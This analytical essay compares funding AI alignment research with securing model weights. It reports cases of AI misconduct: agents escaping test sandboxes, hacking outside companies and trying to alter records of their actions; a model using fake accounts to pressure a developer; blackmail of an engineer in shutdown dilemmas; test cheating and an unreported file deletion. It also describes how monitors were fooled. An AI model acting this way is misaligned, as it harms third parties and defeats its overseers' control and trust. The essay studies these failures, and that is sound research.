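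Refusals also conflict with the aim of many safety researchers to make AI systems "corrigible", meaning that people can correct or redirect them. Corrigibility is a sensible precaution against a model with bad aims, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that a system which accepts any correction also accepts malicious ones. A model that resisted illegitimate orders would be safer in the hands of a tyrant but harder to fix if it misjudged which orders were legitimate.

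For someone who mainly fears coups, the useful parts of the security budget are therefore insider controls and logs. These are comparatively cheap, but they depend on outside institutions that neither security engineers nor alignment researchers can provide.

### Would smaller disasters come first?

Even a person who thinks misuse is likely might put off dealing with it. The blogger Scott Alexander argues for something close to this in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026). He concludes that people worried about AI should not, at least for now, campaign to ban open-weight models.

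He argues that people hate making any sacrifice to prepare for a disaster but react strongly, perhaps too strongly, once one has started. In his view, campaigning in advance uses up the little political goodwill that worried people have, so they should save it for dangers where waiting for the first disaster would be too late. AI takeover is such a danger, because a clever enough system would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning, and because alignment research may take years.

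He thinks misuse is different. If criminals use open-weight models to hack everybody, they will do billions of dollars of damage, and governments will step in long before the internet collapses. Bioterrorism is scarier, but most bioterrorists are incompetent. Among the attacks on Wikipedia's list by non-state groups, the median death toll is zero. AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times as effective, and an AI-assisted attack that killed two people would cause a panic.

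Alexander thinks the best counterargument is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the time AI makes attackers twice as effective and the time it makes them 1,000 times as effective. That increase takes about nine doublings, so if each took two months, there would be 18 months for a warning. If attempts came at random about once every three years, the chance of none in that time would be 61%. Alexander answers that AI will make attempts more common as well as deadlier. If it raised the rate to two a year, the chance of no attempt would fall to 5%. The doubling time and attempt rates are invented, but the example shows how much his answer depends on the frequency of attempts, which none of the uplift trials measures. He adds that hacking alone should get people's attention.

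AI misuse can also serve as a warning only if people know about it. Former Boko Haram members say they used AI years before Juelich's study appeared in July 2026, but this caused no panic in the meantime because hardly anybody knew. An attack that kills two people may look like any other unless investigators find the attacker's conversation with a chatbot.

The larger difficulty is that governments may not be able to respond in time after the warning. A ban on open-weight models would stop new releases, but, as Hadley says, a model already on people's computers "cannot be recalled". A stolen model can't be recalled either. If one of these models turns out to be the dangerous one, the response comes too late. Legislators can pass an emergency law in weeks, but the most secure facilities would take years to build. Alexander's case for waiting is therefore fairly good for policies that governments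 can adopt quickly, but poor for ones that need years of engineering.

Protecting weights also takes little political goodwill, which is scarce. A campaign against open weights has to fight Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta and more than a hundred other signatories of a public letter, but few people campaign against protecting models from spies and criminals. Lab security mostly takes money and engineers' time, so a funder who accepts everything Alexander says about bans could still pay for it.

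Events in 2026 also make his contrast between misuse and takeover less clear. Pazzanese reports that AI agents from four leading companies broke into hundreds of corporate and government systems without being told to, and that OpenAI announced in September that it would pause training of its most advanced models. The pause supports Alexander's view that people act after a shock, but this shock came from AI systems acting on their own, a danger he expected to come without warning. He was writing about a superintelligence that would not be so careless, and clumsy incidents now do not guarantee that a cleverer system would also reveal itself.

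### Could misuse kill everyone?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, gives a more basic reason to put takeover first. He thinks that if AI kills everyone, it will almost certainly be because an AI system wanted to. Killing everyone with a biological weapon would take extensive planning and careful deployment, and very few people want that outcome, since they would die too. He also doubts that a stolen model running on a few computers would be the first to do it, because the same model, or a better one, would already have been running for years in the world's largest data centres. Anyone who fears the stolen copy would therefore have to explain why those more powerful systems had not already killed everyone.

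The reply is that the dangerous period may come before any AI system is strong enough to take over. In those months or years, models could make people steadily better at building weapons, while humans could still contain the threat from the models' own misaligned aims. An attacker would not need a data centre, because getting instructions for a weapon takes very little computing power and the attacker can then do without the model. A hostile AI system might even give the instructions to a terrorist group, since recruiting humans would be an easy way to get physical work done.

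Habryka's argument is persuasive about literal extinction, because most terrorists want something from the survivors. The reply mainly shows that misuse could do terrible damage short of extinction, and a death toll in the hundreds of millions is a good reason to spend money. If Habryka is right, misuse matters less to a funder who cares mainly about humanity's long-term future. But even for that funder, a survivable disaster could make AI takeover more likely, because a society in the middle of an engineered pandemic would be badly placed to supervise powerful AI.

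### Can alignment work make misuse worse?

Someone who fears misuse might go further and see alignment research as part of the problem. The simplest argument, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take from the philosopher Simon Friederich, is that a fully aligned AI system does whatever its operators want, so if it is powerful enough, they can do as they like with everyone else.

They do not think the argument works as it stands, because it matters whose aims the system shares. A system aligned with everybody's interests would have no outsiders to harm. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough not to take over without being a perfectly obedient tool. A model might also be just controllable enough to carry out one catastrophic order, but still unreliable enough to take over later.

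The stronger practical argument is that alignment can make a model more useful to criminals. Without any alignment, a model is too unpredictable for a criminal to plan around. Training on human feedback makes it helpful and honest, and therefore more useful to a murderer. The same training is supposed to make the model refuse harmful requests, but refusals are easy to remove, and the model stays helpful without them. A thief could also learn from the alignment methods and use them to give a second AI system malicious aims.

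Alignment can also be "static" or "dynamic". Static alignment gives a system aims that match its operators' aims today, while dynamic alignment keeps the two matched as the operators change their minds. Dynamic alignment protects better against a system drifting away from human control, but it is also more useful for a long and complicated plot, because the system follows each new instruction. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open which kind current methods produce. They concede that the whole question is speculative and that they examined only a few techniques.

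I'd expect the effect of an extra grant to be smaller than the effect of the field as a whole.

Companies already pay to train models to follow instructions because customers want it, so outside funding for that work would do little to make models more useful to criminals. Funding for testing a model's aims or monitoring what it does would help criminals even less. The worry about misuse applies most to new methods for steering a model precisely, particularly if they work for anyone who has the weights.

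Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think research on robustness leads as directly to catastrophic misuse. A robust model keeps behaving as intended when given unfamiliar or hostile inputs, which makes it harder to jailbreak. But a model that nobody can redirect is a serious problem if its original aims were bad.

Some early work tries to make good behaviour harder to remove by training it in from the start. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good* describes an experiment in which researchers added many examples of well-behaved AI to a model's initial training data. Misaligned behaviour fell from 45% to 9%, and much of the improvement remained after later training. That later training was ordinary, however, whereas a thief would be trying to undo the improvement. If the good behaviour also withstood a deliberate attack, the same alignment spending would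 reduce takeover risk and make a stolen model less useful to the thief.

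## Does fear of AI takeover favour alignment over security?

People who fear AI takeover disagree about how much security matters, even though this fear seems to favour alignment research. Securing a data centre doesn't change what a model is trying to do, but some still think that protecting model weights matters more than almost anything else. Others think it would hardly change the outcome.

### Would a leak make other safety work pointless?

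Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, argues in a short post that people still underrate securing model weights, though they already rate it very highly. He writes that "approximately nothing else matters" if the leading developer can't keep critical models away from others who would run them carelessly.

His argument depends on which safety measures survive a theft. A thief can leave out the developer's monitoring, access limits and filters, and can train away the model's refusals. The measures most likely to survive are those a thief has no wish to reverse. Few thieves want a model that seeks power for itself, so a model's good aims might survive. The removal of dangerous knowledge might survive too. Stein-Perlman thinks it is much harder to make a powerful model that is safe even if stolen than to make one that is safe to run.

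This matters most to people who doubt that alignment will work in time and are relying on AI control instead. A thief who runs a misaligned model unmonitored removes the controls its developer was using to keep it from causing harm. Pessimism about alignment therefore makes security look more valuable to someone who trusts control, whereas it made security look less valuable in the earlier example, where a good outcome needed both alignment and security.

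One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post objected that theft can't be the only thing that matters, because other failures, such as being unable to steer a superintelligent system, are enough for disaster by themselves. The commenter is right, but the objection corrects Stein-Perlman's wording more than his priorities, because if two failures are each fatal, both deserve a great deal of effort.

His case is weakened more if the leading developer is careless too. Another commenter expected every company likely to deploy highly capable systems to scale up about as fast as it could. A theft would then move a model from one careless owner to another. The commenter still thought theft was bad, because each extra owner is another chance for something to go wrong, but didn't think it changed the odds drastically.

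Suppose, for illustration, that a careful developer has a 10% chance of losing control of a model, a careless one has a 60% chance, and the two outcomes are independent. If a careless thief copies a careful developer's model, the chance that at least one of them loses control rises from 10% to 64%. If the developer is also careless, it rises from 60% to 84%. Preventing the theft therefore lowers the risk by 54 percentage points in the first case and 24 in the second. Even 24 is probably too high, because both owners are running the same model, and if it has bad aims when one owner runs it, it probably has them when the other does.

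Other people doubted that a thief would be the main danger. They worried most about whoever first trains a model past the dangerous threshold, because a thief always comes later and knows less. Weights alone teach a thief little about how to build the next model, but Banerjee suspects that anyone able to steal them has probably stolen many of the developer's methods as well. A thief might also copy a model as soon as training ends and be the first to put it to serious use, while the developer is still testing it.

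The most hopeful objection is that careful developers might out-compete careless ones. If they start with most of the world's computing power and safety measures put them at little disadvantage, they might keep most of the power even if some rogue AI systems exist. This argument fails if attacking is much easier than defending, because a large share of the world's chips doesn't protect anyone from an engineered pandemic. The commenter who raised the objection still agreed that people underrate the security of model weights, and thought it might be where additional work now matters most.

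One commenter argued that leaks could help by reducing AI companies' profits, and therefore their incentive to race ahead. The commenter thought this might plausibly outweigh the benefit of keeping models contained. Someone replied that only a sophisticated hacker could steal the weights, and that such a hacker would be unlikely to post them online. This objection seems right, since a spy agency that kept its copy secret would hardly affect the developer's sales. The same person suggested that a heavy tax on AI would more directly reduce the incentive to race.

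### How much is a lead worth?

Security can also lower takeover risk by preserving lead time, which is how long the leading developer has before a rival reaches the same capability. A theft can eliminate much of that time at once. A careful developer can use its lead to test its models, improve its monitoring and do alignment research, but if a rival is close behind, it has to keep advancing or be overtaken.

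In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) describes five situations with different levels of political will to address misalignment. Several of the plans aim for a "handoff", when people turn further work over to AI systems they hope they can trust.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | What safety work gets | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, cooperating closely | About 10 years | Heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled advance in AI |
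| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years of lead time | A focused safety effort |
| C | The leading company | 2 to 9 months of lead time | A rapid and possibly "janky" handoff |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited amount of computing power | Get research out of the models and prepare a handoff that is plausibly safe |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing | Build political will |

Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The plans differ in lead time, but also in how many people are trying to prevent a takeover and how much they can spend, so the difference in risk can't all be credited to lead time. A company with perfect security would still be in Plan E if nobody there worked on safety.

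Security should therefore matter most to takeover risk when somebody has a lead and intends to use it. In Plan C, the leading company is only a few months ahead, and a single theft could erase most of that lead. Plans A and B probably need strong security too, because a slow and careful programme won't stay ahead for long if a less careful group can copy its models. The small team in Plan D has no lead of its own to protect and would probably gain more from better ways to test and control the models it already has. Greenblatt thinks efforts should focus mainly on Plans C and D, which makes the attitudes of company staff and leaders very important.

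For example, suppose a company has a six-month lead, each month of safety work lowers takeover risk by one percentage point, and there is a 30% chance of a theft that would shorten the lead by four months. If the company would spend its whole lead on safety, preventing the theft would lower expected takeover risk by 1.2 points (0.3 × 4 × 1). If it would spend a quarter of the lead on safety and the rest on new products, preventing the theft would lower expected risk by only 0.3 points. The numbers are made up, but they show why someone might reasonably ask what a company plans to do with its lead before paying to protect it.

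Dan Braun, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks that if AGI arrives soon, other Western groups and perhaps Chinese ones will very likely build it within a year of the first developer, even if nobody can steal from that developer. A good outcome then requires either that the spread of such systems is safe or that something stops the other groups within that year. Braun thinks only strong intervention by the US government could stop them, short of a crippling world war over AI. If he is right, a company's security mostly gives a government time to act.

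### Small improvements and large ones

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder now called Coefficient Giving, compares several ways of reducing takeover risk. For each, he asks what a small improvement would achieve, and what a huge success would achieve if the other efforts were going badly.

A small improvement in alignment could be enough if the problem is fairly easy. Slightly more accurate feedback in training might determine whether the first roughly human-level systems do what their supervisors intend. One convincing demonstration of a model that hides its bad behaviour could also strengthen the case for safety standards. A huge success would be a technique that works on systems far more capable than people and is cheap enough for every company to use. Such a technique could produce a world where aligned systems heavily outnumber misaligned ones, though Karnofsky doesn't expect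 it soon.

On security, by contrast, Karnofsky thinks a handful of excellent people could make a very large difference, because protection is so poor at present. But he sees little prospect of a huge success. The one exception, which he calls somewhat far-fetched, is an environment secure enough to hold misaligned systems significantly more capable than humans. Even a company that prevented all theft would still face the risk that its own model is misaligned.

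So a funder who wants a dependable improvement has good reason to choose security, while one hoping to solve the whole problem has to bet on alignment. Karnofsky's optimism about small security improvements seems to conflict with the earlier point that fixing one weakness achieves little while others remain. Lead time partly resolves this conflict, because a defence that makes a theft take months instead of days still gives the developer those months. Karnofsky also expects that a thief may need to rebuild much of the software and working practice around a model to get its full benefit. Delay helps less against terrorists, who can do a great deal of harm with a model several months old.

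Karnofsky also disagrees with people who think security needs no special attention because companies can hire ordinary professionals to do it.

### Does strict security slow down safety research?

Brundage takes seriously the worry that strong security would slow AI research in general. Braun suspects that safety research would suffer more than other research. Nobody has a general theory of how to align powerful systems, so most safety work consists of experimenting on the most intelligent model available. That requires many people to have access to the model that a security team most wants to restrict.

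He lists several other drawbacks. Researchers would wait for approval before running experiments or using new tools. They might not be allowed to take much data out of an experiment in case it revealed something about the weights, which would be a particular problem for interpretability. They would have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with and would see fewer of other teams' results. They would also lose much of the help the newest models could give, because nobody could yet trust those models inside a secure network. This loss grows as models get better at research.

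Braun doesn't estimate the slowdown, but a simple example shows how large it would have to be to outweigh the benefit of strict security. Suppose a company has a six-month lead and faces a 50% chance of a theft that would shorten that lead by three months. Without strict security, it can expect 4.5 months of lead. If strict security prevented the theft but slowed safety research by a third, the company would get only four months' worth of research done in its six-month lead. At a slowdown of a quarter, the two options would allow the same amount of research. Preventing the theft also keeps the model away from a careless thief, so a company might accept a larger slowdown.

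Recent experience supports part of Braun's argument. OpenAI halted some training to strengthen its research environments after its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, and it reports significant costs and delays to its research on leading models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a security effort that began in April. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. These cases show that security takes a lot of effort, but much of that effort was diverted from products and new models rather than from safety research. Someone who fears takeover may welcome such delays, unless a less careful rival uses them to catch up.

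Braun still wants companies to invest in security, and he thinks the costs are small given the danger of what they are building. He also thinks partial protection is useful, even if the best state hackers can get through it. A government that steals a model has its own reasons to keep it from terrorists, so it still matters how many groups can steal the model and which ones they are.

### Sabotage as a route to takeover

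Theft gives someone else a copy of a model, whereas sabotage damages the original or its safeguards. Braun argues that sabotage alone could cause a catastrophe. If a model already has bad aims and only the company's controls are holding it back, a saboteur needs only to weaken those controls for the model to cause a catastrophe. If the model is well aligned, the company will probably have fewer controls on it, so a saboteur who corrupted its aims would meet less resistance. Braun thinks the well-aligned model may be harder to defend.

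Braun expects hostile groups to be less interested in sabotage than in theft. A government could obviously use a stolen model, but would gain little from an uncontrollable one in someone else's data centre. It might still create one by accident, if it tampered with a rival's model only to cause delay and left the model with worse aims. Braun also thinks that once a company is reasonably well protected against theft, sabotage would be so much easier that people who worry about rogue AI should worry about it more. Limits on outgoing data slow down a thief but do little against a saboteur, who doesn't need to take anything out.

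Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* puts theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models under a single security goal. Estimates of the share of takeover risk that security can address should count all three. Doing so can change whether security or alignment comes out ahead, because in the earlier additive example, raising that share from 0.1 to 0.2 was enough to keep security ahead however likely takeover became. Ngo points out that alignment work on detecting hidden aims also helps here.

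### Agents that broke out of their tests

Until 2026, the idea of security against a company's own AI was based mostly on thought experiments and laboratory demonstrations. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are real cases, and they involve failures of both security and alignment.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that agents, mostly running on a research model OpenAI never meant to release, escaped their isolated environments and reached the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an investigation by the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research, about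 1,200 agents that should have been working separately used an improvised message board to help one another over one week, and 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. Within hours, the agents found a way to get the answers. They kept going because they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, so days of hacking did not raise their scores. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data.

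OpenAI first saw the Hugging Face incident mainly as a security problem. Its later account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, says that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that this was misalignment even though the system was, in a sense, only doing what it was told, because people always expected misalignment to look like that. It also gives reasons to be less alarmed: a hacking test naturally suggests hacking, OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards, and some experts suspect that the company set up the test environment badly.

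For budgets, asking what would have prevented the incident is more useful than deciding what to call it. Some preventive measures would have cost little. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be a little generous, since OpenAI improved its monitoring techniques with hindsight while investigating. Alerts also help only if people act on them. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue.

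Extremely strict limits on outgoing data are very useful against weight theft, but they would have helped much less here. The agents needed an internet connection, and even a slow one is enough to attack another company, whereas stealing weights means moving terabytes of data. Someone who wants security against AI takeover should therefore care more about isolating and monitoring AI agents than about slowing theft, although a good programme would do both.

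### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

Anthropic's incidents are more informative about alignment because the company changed its mind about them. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that its models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them with access. The company judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It was encouraged that its newest model had stopped once it identified its target as real.

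In a later and much longer analysis, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed, and concluded that the models had shown two kinds of misalignment. The models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems around them were real, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

Researchers tested this by rerunning the models from points in the middle of the incidents with the evidence changed. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation, it mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A mistaken belief that it was in a simulation therefore can't fully explain what it did. The newest model's good behaviour was also less reliable than it had seemed, because it continued the attack in most of the reruns. But some of Anthropic's later models did better. In an imitation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely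 harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Disconnecting a test machine is also far easier than correcting a model's judgment, which seems to favour spending on security, but isolation only works where an agent doesn't need the internet. In separate tests reported in August, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents using OpenAI's technology did the same. Companies sell agents largely to work on live systems, so a customer's agent has to behave well while connected.

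None of these incidents was an attempt to take over the world. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Some of OpenAI's agents went further and tried to alter records of what they had done, but the investigators found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The incidents are strong evidence that models will break rules to complete a task, but much weaker evidence that they will pursue power for its own sake.

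They also give companies more reason to pay for containment themselves. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Legal experts question whether the law covers internal research. An outside funder might add more by paying for independent investigations than by paying for containment. METR and Redwood took no money from OpenAI for theirs, and their agreement with the company excluded the quality of its safeguards.

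### Would a superintelligent system escape anyway?

Many people who fear takeover think that containment will fail when it matters most. They expect a system far more intelligent than its guards to find a way out that none of them had thought of, or to persuade somebody to let it out. They therefore think that spending money on containment gives people a false sense of safety, and that only AI systems with good aims would offer any lasting protection.

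The 2026 incidents make this objection more convincing. OpenAI's agents were far from superintelligent, yet they combined several previously unknown software flaws to leave an environment that the company had tested. Monitoring has a related weakness. In a trial by Anthropic, new monitors that review a model's written reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning persuaded them that the environment was simulated. A more capable system might be more persuasive. Anthropic's other new monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

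The best answer, which Thiergart gives, is that containment only has to hold while models are roughly as capable as people, so that developers can study them and use them for alignment research. Karnofsky thinks that human-level systems might arrive only months before far more capable ones, but that the human-level systems could do a lot of work in that time.

This answer assumes that a company can tell when a model has become too capable or too badly behaved for its containment, which is doubtful at present. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment as severe as it later found. A company that can't tell how a model will behave can't know how long its security will hold, so even someone who mainly wants containment has a reason to fund better tests of models' aims.

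## How much does extra alignment work achieve, and can it wait?

Someone who puts the chance of AI takeover at 30% has a strong reason to want better-aligned models, but should fund alignment research only if it lowers that chance. In the earlier additive example, a sum spent on alignment cut takeover risk by 1%, but would have had to cut it by 1.8% to match the same sum spent on security. Those figures were invented, and no study has measured the real ones. The nearest evidence comes from 2026 tests of how models behave after different kinds of training.

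### Training that carries over to new situations

In 2025, Anthropic showed that AI models from several companies sometimes did harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent this even in situations the training hadn't covered. They retrained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on different sets of text, then tested whether it would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across the three tests. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads.

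| Extra training text | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| An AI in similar dilemmas resists temptation | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, but the AI also reasons about its values | About 29 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| An AI advises people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The first set contained about 10,000 examples of an AI doing the right thing in nearly the same situation, but reduced misbehaviour by only a third. The advice was far more effective for its size, but only when it was good. Claude produced the good advice by rewriting each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

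These results suggest that additional money should go to finding better methods before more training data. Nearly tripling the data reduced misbehaviour from 3% to 1%, while a better method achieved the same result with 1/28 as much text.

Some alignment spending can do harm by raising a model's test scores while making the test less useful as a warning. Training on close imitations of the tests improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on such imitations, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had broader training.

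The broader methods held up better. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefits of this kind of training also lasted through a later stage of trial-and-error learning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they had been trained on beforehand. This gives developers a new way to shape a model, but they can't tell what a model will learn just by looking at its alignment examples.

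Kutasov's team worked mainly with smaller models, and it doesn't believe its methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating. Anthropic had used the methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, presumably including Mythos 5. Yet in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The tests were meant to elicit hacking and Anthropic's usual safeguards against it were off, so the rate is weak evidence about the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

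XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models did better, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. Either the training had improved or the models were more aware of being tested. Alignment work is succeeding if the first explanation is right but may have achieved nothing if the second is, and the same test scores fit both. Cotra (2026) writes more generally in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. It is hard to know whether training has simply taught them to do well on alignment tests.

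In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was more pessimistic. He writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is partly consistent with the May results, because Kutasov's team also found that the obvious method generalized poorly. Lindsey is judging from experience and gives no failure rate. The advice experiment shows what a very good alignment project can achieve, but Lindsey's assessment is probably a better guide to what a typical one does.

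Even a very good result is hard to translate into takeover risk. Cutting the rate of one kind of misbehaviour from 22% to 1% removes about 95% of it. If that kind of misbehaviour accounted for 2% of takeover risk, the project would cut takeover risk by 1.9%. That would be just enough to match security in the additive example, if the two cost the same. But the share could be far below 2% if takeover would mostly come from hidden aims that these tests never bring out.

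### What do cheating rates show?

Cheating is the misbehaviour that Kutasov's methods were least likely to fix, and there are now independent figures for it. The security startup Gray Swan tests how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it.

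OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and the seven best models all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Google's models ranged from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8% for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%.

The spread suggests that developers with high rates could improve a lot by adopting what others already do. They might gain more per extra dollar from copying known methods than from new research. But the tracker doesn't show which methods produced the low rates or what they cost, and the companies differ in many ways besides their alignment work. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers can't easily train on them, though a model might still recognise that it is being tested.

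A low rate can also add up to a lot of cheating, since an agent that cheats on 0.8% of tasks will cheat about 8,000 times in a million. Rates depend heavily on the task too. When the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking problems in July, all five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

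Deleting a colleague's file is far less serious than taking over the world, so the best reason to care about such offences is that they may lead to worse ones. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) describes Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. If so, money spent on stopping cheating during training may prevent other problems as well. Even then, a model could behave well on routine tasks and still have dangerous aims.

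### Low risk because the models are limited

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models probably can't hide strong abilities, are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive hidden misalignment, and work under safeguards that would probably stop most of the remaining harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that catastrophic risk from misalignment was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or the alignment training.

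METR's reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light, because METR worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

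The reviewers didn't measure the effect of alignment training, so their conclusion doesn't show that it fails. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe would be low-risk whether its training had worked or not. But if they are right that today's models pose little catastrophic risk, today's alignment spending can't remove much of that risk from them, and nearly all its value lies in its effect on later models.

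That protection is already shrinking. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low" in August. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a version of a document written for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about later ones. So the alignment work most worth funding is work that will still hold for much more capable models, and Lindsey complains that results often don't carry over even to new situations for the same model.

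### Brundage's case for starting with security

If most of the danger lies in later models, a funder might ask whether alignment research can wait for them. Miles Brundage thinks it can wait more easily than security can. In *Why Security Comes First*, written just before the second Trump administration took office, he calls security even more urgent than safety, which he loosely defines as the absence of accidents.

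Brundage's main reason is timing. Companies were years from being able to keep out well-resourced states, and much of the remaining work was physical. Designing and building secure chips takes longer than the gap between one generation of AI models and the next, as does designing and building secure data centres or sorting out security clearances. Safety research mostly involves software and ideas, so AI can speed it up more easily. A "safe-ish" model can help developers design the training that makes its successor safer. Brundage doesn't like the idea of leaving safety until later, and says that in practice people should work on both security and safety.

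Suppose a grant would pay for 100 researcher-years of alignment work now. If AI triples researchers' output within two years, a funder who waits could buy the equivalent of 300. Even with a 40% chance that dangerous models arrive first and the money comes too late, waiting yields the equivalent of 180 researcher-years on average. Waiting has no similar benefit for a secure facility that takes five years to build, because delaying the funding by two years delays the facility by two years.

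Brundage also argues that safety work depends on security, because developers can't make a model controllable while outsiders are altering it or poisoning its data. This argument is strong if companies plan to hand alignment research to AI systems, since a saboteur who corrupted those systems could corrupt all the research they produce. But it doesn't show that security has to reach the highest level before useful alignment work can start. The 2026 experiments all took place at a company that admits it couldn't stop a top state attacker.

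Brundage's other argument is that companies have less reason to get security right than safety, because a company pays to prevent a theft while much of the harm would fall on people outside it. Safety has some of the same problems, and he admits that he doesn't do the comparison justice. But the similarity between the two was more convincing before 2026. A company whose agents break into other people's systems now faces bad publicity and possible fines, which gives it a commercial reason to spend on alignment and containment, while a quiet theft by a spy agency still costs it very little.

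### Can AI do the research yet?

Automated safety research was mostly a prediction when Brundage wrote, but much of it has since come true. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. In September, OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities and judged which results to pursue. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

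AI is also getting good at some of the work of choosing what to try, which is supposed to be the hard part of research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, built AI agents that worked on ten known failures, such as deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour on one chip and tried to improve the model's scores on public safety tests. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer audit conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results.

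Those agents worked on problems that people had already defined and knew how to measure. A model can be very good at raising its scores on such problems and still fail to invent a fundamentally new approach. A harder test would be to ask it for a training method as good as a recent human invention it hadn't seen.

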